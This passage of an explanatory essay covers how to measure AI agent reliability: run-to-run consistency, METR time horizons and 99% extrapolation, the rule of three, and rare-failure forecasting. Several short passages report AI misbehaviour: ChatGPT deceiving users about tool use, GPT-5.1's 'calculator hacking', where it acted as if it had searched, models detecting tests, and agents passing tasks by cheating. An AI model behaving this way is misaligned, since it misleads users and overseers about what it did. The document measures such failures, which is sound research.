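Repeated failure is even more common when the tasks are hard for every model. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models' results on the 108 tasks of Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses applications such as Gmail and Notion. Each model attempted each task three times. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Randomness was probably not the main obstacle, because about 85% of all failed runs came from pairs that failed all three times,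 although some of those might have succeeded on a fourth run. Lee, who concentrates on the mixed results, nevertheless argues that many failures reflect unreliability rather than a lack of ability.

Lee's account of the mixed results may help explain why variance grows with run length. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs used. A model's failed and successful runs kept to these tools about equally well for the first half, and then the failed runs drifted away. After one call to an unusual tool, the next call was about 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee takes the drift to be a cause of failure, but an agent may also try unusual tools because its attempt is already going badly.

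### Tasks can matter more than models

In some tests, the choice of model made less difference than the wording of the task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The details they passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with a similarity of 0.69.

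The similarity of these details was 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent model on this measure, ahead of the larger GPT-4.1, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B, however, was clearly less consistent than the rest in its choice of tools.

Only four of the tasks were vague, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some differences between runs are not faults, because a vague request has several reasonable answers. Yagubyan found no significant link between varying details and failure, but agents that varied their choice of tools failed more often. The refund shop might still gain more from clarifying its policy than from buying a better model. If the policy does not say whether the 30 days include the day of delivery, even a very capable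 model could decide differently on different runs.

An agent can also be more consistent on repeated attempts at one task than across tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) trained a program to predict whether a coding agent would succeed from features of its run, such as the number of steps and errors. They then compared which features drove the prediction from one run to another. For an agent based on Llama 405B, the similarity was 0.35 between attempts at the same task and only 0.07 across all runs. For GPT-4o, which solved about the same share of tasks, the similarity across all runs was 0.81. The Llama agents ran on different agent software from GPT-4o, so the model may not explain the gap, and the GPT-4o figure comes from only 116 runs. Still, repeating the same request would not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

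These differences in tasks and measures account for much of the disagreement between studies, and the range of models tested also contributes. Hägele and colleagues' results on model size come from one family of models, while Rabanser and colleagues compared several generations of models from three companies. Mehta's four models were all fairly accurate on HotpotQA, so none was weak enough to look consistent by failing every time.

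### Is a capable enough model automatically reliable?

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the gift-card and erratic models do, so reliability is worth measuring separately. Doing so would be pointless for a perfect model, which is always consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this exception but say that it has almost no practical relevance. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep producing harder benchmarks.

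They concede too little about consistency in their reply. For a given accuracy $A$, outcomes vary most when the model has the same chance of success on every task. Outcome consistency is therefore at least $(2A-1)^2$, and two runs of the same task disagree at most $2A(1-A)$ of the time on average.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Greatest possible disagreement between two runs |
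|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 98% | 0.92 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.2% |

We can infer little about a model's consistency from 80% accuracy, but a model that is 99.9% accurate has little room to be inconsistent, even though it still makes some mistakes. The argument about harder benchmarks is also weaker for a fixed job, such as handling refund requests. The requests do not get harder when researchers write harder benchmarks, so a better model could eventually get nearly all of them right.

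The reply is stronger on the nature of the remaining errors. At 98% accuracy, the erratic model has the lowest possible consistency score, 0.92, and the gift-card model has the highest, 1, but a reader could hardly tell from these scores that the two need different remedies. High accuracy also does not limit the harm a single failure can do. A model that is right 99.9% of the time could report the same confidence in its rare mistakes as in its correct answers, and those mistakes could involve its largest refunds.

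The limits in the table also apply only to the inputs that the accuracy figure covers. An agent that scores 99.9% on neatly written requests might do much worse on the same requests with typos. If the shop included such requests in the test, the accuracy figure would reflect the problem. The objection could therefore be revised to say that a model is consistent if it is accurate on every input it receives in use. But the shop would then have to establish that accuracy, which is harder than scoring well on a benchmark.

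The newest models in Princeton's tracker date from April and May 2026. They were much more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tested some later models on 122 long, difficult professional tasks with checkable results. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These pass rates do not measure consistency, and at this level they hardly constrain it, since an agent that passes 45.9% of tasks could have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

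## How quickly does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every step has to succeed, a small cut in the error rate per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. This is the strongest argument that more capable models will also be more reliable, and measurements of AI agents on software tasks broadly support it at success rates of 50% and 80%. There are no comparable measurements at 99%, and two reasonable estimates of the longest task an agent can complete that reliably may differ by a factor of 20.

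### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose the shop asks an agent to reconcile a month's refunds with its bank records. The job takes 100 steps, each step uses the result of the one before, and any mistake makes the final total wrong. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it gets the whole job right about 37% of the time.

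An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets 99.9% of steps right. The two agents would look almost the same on a test of single steps, but the better one finishes the job 90% of the time.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time | Steps it can complete 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

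Each time the error rate per step falls to a tenth, the agent can handle a task ten times as long with the same reliability. But by the same arithmetic, an agent that can complete a 693-step task half the time can reach 99% reliability only on tasks of 10 steps or fewer.

The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If the 99% agent noticed and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, it would do as well as the 99.9% agent. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent could instead reconcile 99 months out of 100 perfectly and get every step wrong in the remaining month, because the bank changed its file format. It would still get 99% of steps right on average, but it would complete 99% of jobs. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, as Lee found with unusual tool calls. An error rate measured on the early steps would then underestimate the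 error rate over a long job.

### How METR measures time horizons

The steps in real work are hard to count because two agents may divide the same job differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The agent usually works several times faster than people do.

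By early 2026, METR had 228 tasks in its collection, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Long tasks are expensive to time, so for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more it relied on estimates. Each agent attempts every task several times, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff look for agents that passed by cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

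$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 1.

Many short tasks done separately are still short tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The shop's monthly reconciliation is a long task, but its 1,000 daily refund requests are short ones, because a wrong decision on one doesn't affect the next.

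| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | about 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The figures for the strongest models are very uncertain. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence for an upper limit. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's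 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful.

Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability is the main problem with these models, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the results much more. If an agent should fail only one task in a hundred, a single task whose scoring program rejects correct answers could double its measured failure rate.

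### Half of the tasks, or half of the time?

A 50% success rate can result from systematic errors, random errors, or both. METR's results for GPT-5 show both kinds, at a time when it estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

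If every attempt had been a coin toss, almost all the tasks would have had mixed results, because six tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time. So the steps in these tasks cannot all carry the same small, random risk. Much of GPT-5's failure was systematic, and retrying would have helped little. Even if every mixed task was a coin toss, a failed attempt at a task from this group had only about a one in six chance of succeeding on a rerun.

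An operator who knew in advance which tasks were in the dependable third could give GPT-5 two-hour tasks from that group with much better than even odds of success. The operator cannot identify those tasks from the time horizon alone, because tasks in all three groups take people about the same time.

### From 50% to 99%

Estimating a 99% horizon requires extending a curve beyond what METR has measured well. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Toby Ord, Forethought, 2025) proposes a simple curve from survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. If the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and three-hour tasks an eighth of the time.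 The arithmetic is the same as for chained steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, using one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, $k$, that allows the hazard rate to change:

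$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The hazard rate is constant when $k$ is 1, but when $k$ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on, so failures come disproportionately early. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that he was persuaded that hazard rates decline because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

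The two curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but very different results far from it. The results below are for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
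| 99.9% | 42 seconds | half a second |

The Weibull curve predicts a higher chance of success on very long tasks, with 20% for a 32-hour task against 6% with a constant hazard rate. But under the same curve, an operator who needs 99% reliability could give the agent only tasks that take a person less than half a minute.

An agent's average hazard rate can fall over time even if its rate within each task is constant. This happens if some tasks of a given length are easy for the agent and others are hard, as the GPT-5 results suggest. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so a larger share of the tasks still running are easy. A falling hazard rate therefore need not mean that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

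The Weibull curve is not clearly the right one either. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better, and in METR's tests the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. But Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

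METR's formula helps explain why the estimates differ so much. If the 50% horizon stays the same and the 80% horizon halves, the 99% horizon falls to a tenth of its original value. METR found that its choice of curve could change Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two, so it could easily change the 99% horizon by a factor of ten. The problem arises partly because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower along its whole length, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

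The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible method and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A smooth curve relating reliability to human time could mislead an operator about short tasks, where a 99% horizon would probably lie.

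### Will the 99% horizon grow at the same rate?

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Hamilton's analysis offers some support, since $k$ hardly changed as models improved. Progress came from the other parameter, which stretches the whole curve. If that continues, every horizon, including the 99% one, will grow by the same factor. METR also found that its logistic curve predicted held-out tasks best when all models shared one slope, which again implies that horizons at different reliability levels grow in proportion.

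Individual models are less regular. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. With Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was again about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the wider gap at Opus 4.6 may have been noise.

If the trend did hold at 99%, the choice of curve would have a limited effect on forecasts. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach the length of today's 50% horizon in about 2.2 years with a constant hazard rate and about 3.7 years with the Weibull curve. A twentyfold error in the 99% horizon would shift the date by about 19 months.

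However, the trend could fail to hold at high reliability, because an agent may have some small chance of failing at any task, however short, for instance by misreading an instruction. Measurements at 50% and 80% would barely reveal this. METR tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, prompted by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. An agent with that ceiling has no 99.9% horizon, and a longer 50% horizon would not give it one. Developers would have to reduce these failures separately. METR's expectation is a reasonable forecast for moderate reliability, but it cannot replace a measurement at 99%. A shop that wants to use an agent now needs to know the agent's current horizon as well as how fast it is growing.

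Mistakes may also matter less in METR's tasks than in real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. Success might fall faster with length in the reconciliation job, where one wrong entry makes the total wrong.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on staff's own tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining severalfold difference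 to the messiness of real work.

People can also help an agent partway through a long task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that counts these tasks measures the agent and its supervisor together, because the supervisor corrects some errors that would otherwise compound.

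### Comparing agents with people

A 99% success rate may be the wrong standard, since people also fail at long tasks. It may be fairer to compare models with people on tasks of the same length. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so GPT-5's 50% horizon was already longer than theirs.

Human success rates fall more slowly. With a constant hazard rate, the testers would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Hamilton's value of $k$ for them is about 0.37. On METR's fitted curves, GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers up to about four and a half hours and less reliable beyond that. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also offers a simpler explanation, that the testers differed in ability. The less able ones would fail early and the stronger ones would determine the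 success rate on long tasks, so the group's rate would fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

On METR's logistic curve, Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to the human pattern. Its success rate fell almost as slowly as the human testers' and was higher than theirs at any task length worth testing. On the Weibull curve, however, its $k$ was similar to that of other agents, and Ord is puzzled by the discrepancy.

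The comparison depends heavily on how good the testers were. They were skilled but did not know the projects. Some failed because they gave up or ran out of time after eight hours, while the agents had no time limit. The fitted human curve gives a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks. If better motivated or better prepared people had managed 50% on those tasks, Opus 4.5 would have led only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes.

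The human data are also a poor guide to 99% reliability. With $k$ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. No useful task is that short, so either the curve doesn't hold for short tasks or the testers' failures had little to do with task length.

A comparison with people could still help the shop decide whether to give the reconciliation to an agent or a freelance bookkeeper. METR's testers are a reasonable stand-in for a freelancer, who would be seeing the accounts for the first time, but a poor one for an employee who has reconciled them every month for years.

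## How much testing does a low failure rate require?

METR publishes no 99% time horizon, and some jobs need failure rates far below 1%. To show that a system fails at most once in $N$ uses, testers need to see about $3N$ successes in a row. That is easy for a rate of one in a thousand, feasible for one in a million if a computer can generate and mark the tests, and nearly always infeasible for one in a billion. Even a long run of successes shows little if the tests differ from real use, the system has since changed, many tests repeat the same task, or the marking is unreliable. Tests of language models often have at least one of these problems.

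### The rule of three

Suppose the refund model decides each request wrongly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets $n$ requests right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If the shop sees $n$ successes and no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

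| Failure rate to show | Successes needed, with no failures | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A model that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a mistake. The chance rises to 22% if the failure rate is half that, and to 74% if it is a tenth. The shop could plan a test that allows one mistake, but that would take about 4,700 requests.

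Measuring a low failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below some limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that fails once in 100,000 runs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

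### A million years of testing

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than $10^{-9}$. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed.

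| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are optimistic because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. To show the rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the system for about three times as long without a failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

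Engineers usually repair each bug they find during testing, though, so failures become rarer. They can fit a reliability-growth model, a curve that describes this improvement, to predict the latest version's failure rate with less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would need that probability to be about $3\times10^{-15}$.

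On the fitted curve, engineers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve still holds at failure rates billions of times lower than any in the data.

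### What earlier evidence can add

An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, to examine how much this knowledge could contribute. Someone who starts with almost no opinion and then watches a system run for $t$ hours without failing should give it about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify about even odds on the next thousand, but come nowhere near justifying confidence in the next million.

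A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability helps, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In a simple version of the calculation, an engineer initially gives the system an even chance of lasting $b$ hours. After $t$ hours without a failure, the engineer should give it an even chance of lasting another $b+t$ hours. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the engineer must have started with a $b$ of 999,000 hours.

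Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such a belief, including careful development, the record of similar products and formal proof. They concluded that none of these could at the time justify the failure rates required of the most critical systems. A good record helps only if the new product really resembles the old ones, and the old ones rarely ran long enough to support a very low rate.

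For a language model, the obvious prior evidence is the record of the version it replaces. Strictly, though, an update resets the count of successes to zero, because the new version might fail on requests that the old one handled. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving the user about tool use. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

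The old version's record was still useful, since assuming that nothing would change predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well overall as the researchers' own method. But an old version's record can't include a kind of failure that first appears in a new version. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

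The shop would have this problem with any very low target. It needs eight years of ordinary business to collect 3 million decisions, and its provider will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### Are language models cheap enough to test?

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Let $K$ be the number of inputs a system receives per hour in use, $t$ the length of the mission in hours, $P$ the permitted probability of failure and $R$ the time needed to test one input. The expected wait for the first failure is then

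$$D\approx\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

If a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run them quickly, $D$ can be short. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice. Flight-control software has to take inputs quickly, slower systems usually need longer to compute each answer, and someone must decide whether each answer is right.

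Language models fit the exception better than aircraft do. The shop receives only 1,000 requests a day, but a provider can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once. If each decision cost one cent, 3 million runs would cost $30,000 and 3 billion would cost $30 million. For an agent that costs $10 a run, even 3 million runs would cost $30 million. Most users could therefore afford to test for a failure rate of one in a million on short tasks, but not one in a billion.

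The requests and the marking are harder to obtain. The shop needs 3 million different requests that match its operating distribution, along with the right decision for each. At one minute per decision, an employee would need 50,000 hours to mark them all. A program could generate the requests and answers instead, but the result would then apply to the program's requests and not necessarily to the customers'.

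Kim and colleagues took this approach with school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which produced about 100,000 versions with known answers. The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

When failures cluster, testers can use importance sampling, which means testing the inputs most likely to fail more often and then weighting the results to correct for this. If the shop raised gift-card requests from 2% to 50% of its tests, it would count each gift-card failure as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, of a failure. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to find the failure-prone values and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. This let them distinguish two models that were both more than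 99.9% accurate on one template. After a majority vote over 16 answers, one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%.

A saving of that size would make many tests practical, but it depends on knowing how often each input occurs. Kim and colleagues knew this because they wrote the templates. The algorithm also has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. Most of the failure rates they measured were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 meant by "five nines" in the paper's title.

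*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for a single prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects the estimate for the change. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the unaltered model would usually include no harmful ones.

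In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those an endless one, then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an endless answer. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate such probabilities. But for prompts they used strings of tokens that a formula generates from random numbers, and they warn that the results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often users will see a failure.

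### Tests that do not match real use

The most direct way to match the operating distribution is to replay past usage. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Across several GPT-5 releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 1.75. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the factor was 2.44.

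A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and replayed conversations avoid this problem. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

In one case, the team predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a difference between the software used for the replay and the software that ran ChatGPT. Changes in users' conversations contributed much less. A shop could make the same mistake by testing its model with a simplified copy of the order database.

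Replay will probably miss failures that are very rare relative to the sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

If the shop writes only 100 test requests to save effort, runs each one 30 times, and sees all 3,000 runs succeed, it should count 100 successes, because it doesn't know which kind of errors its model makes. By the rule of three, 100 successes limit the failure rate only to about 3%. Counting all 3,000 would lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, which would be fair for the erratic model because each run is a new chance to fail. But the gift-card model could pass the whole test and still get 2% of customers' requests wrong. There is a 13% chance that none of 100 random requests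 involves a gift card, and rerunning the same requests doesn't change that.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose testers choose $M$ tasks at random and run each one $N$ times. If $\rho$ is the model's chance of success on a task, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ from task to task, then the average success rate $\bar p$ has variance

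$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{M}}_{\text{differences between tasks}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}}_{\text{noise between runs}}$$

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. With 100 requests and 30 runs each, the standard error would be 0.26 percentage points for the erratic model, which is equally likely to fail on every request. For the gift-card model, it would be 1.4 points however many times the shop ran each request.

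In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. With the smaller error, a ten-point improvement between two models could look convincing when it might easily be due to the choice of tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the model will do, and running the same tasks more times cannot correct a biased sample. It also underestimates the uncertainty when no failures are observed. If a task succeeds in all 20 of its runs, its estimated variance is zero, but by the exact version of the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

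### When the answer key is wrong

A test's answer key can also be wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and retail task in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found many faulty answer keys. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only if the customer does one of these, but the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the policy.

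Other tasks were ambiguous. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the answer key accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks lacked some necessary detail. They estimate that the errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail ones. When they corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, researchers there dropped 24 airline tasks because of errors that included wrong passenger details and requests for flights on dates that had already passed.

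Errors on this scale make a benchmark useless for measuring low failure rates, but much smaller ones matter too. Suppose a marking program wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct answers and misses a share $m$ of real failures. The failure rate it reports is

$$q=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $f$ is 1 in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to fail 3,000 times in 3 million tests. Staff can check those 3,000 reports by hand. Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody will recheck 3 million passes. If the program misses half of all failures at random, a test with no reported failures bounds the failure rate at $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a refund that the customer never confirmed, the test puts no bound on how often that kind happens.

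### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can often estimate how likely a language model was to fail on an input that it got right, whereas a test of a conventional program shows only a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such estimates to predict failures in a much larger set of queries than they test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour, and estimate it from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers to the same query.

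Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain some that are worse. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that exceed a given score should then follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. A test of 1,000 queries might show how the risk grows from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000, and the extended line then predicts the risk of the worst query in 100,000.

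In the main experiments, Claude models received queries seeking instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but too rough to support a guarantee. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

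The extrapolation assumes two things. The first is that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model. The second is that the line continues beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions, but a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the theory applies.

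The erratic model would suit the method, since its 2% risk of failure could be measured on any request. But another model might always fail on one request in 100,000 and never on any other. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find elicitation probabilities of zero throughout, so the method would have no trend to extend. The method is therefore most likely to miss systematic errors with a sharp boundary.

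Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets of queries up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so developers would want to forecast much further. But checking such a forecast in advance would require the enormous test that the method is supposed to replace.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Driverless cars are among the few learned systems used enough to apply the rule of three to a serious failure. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

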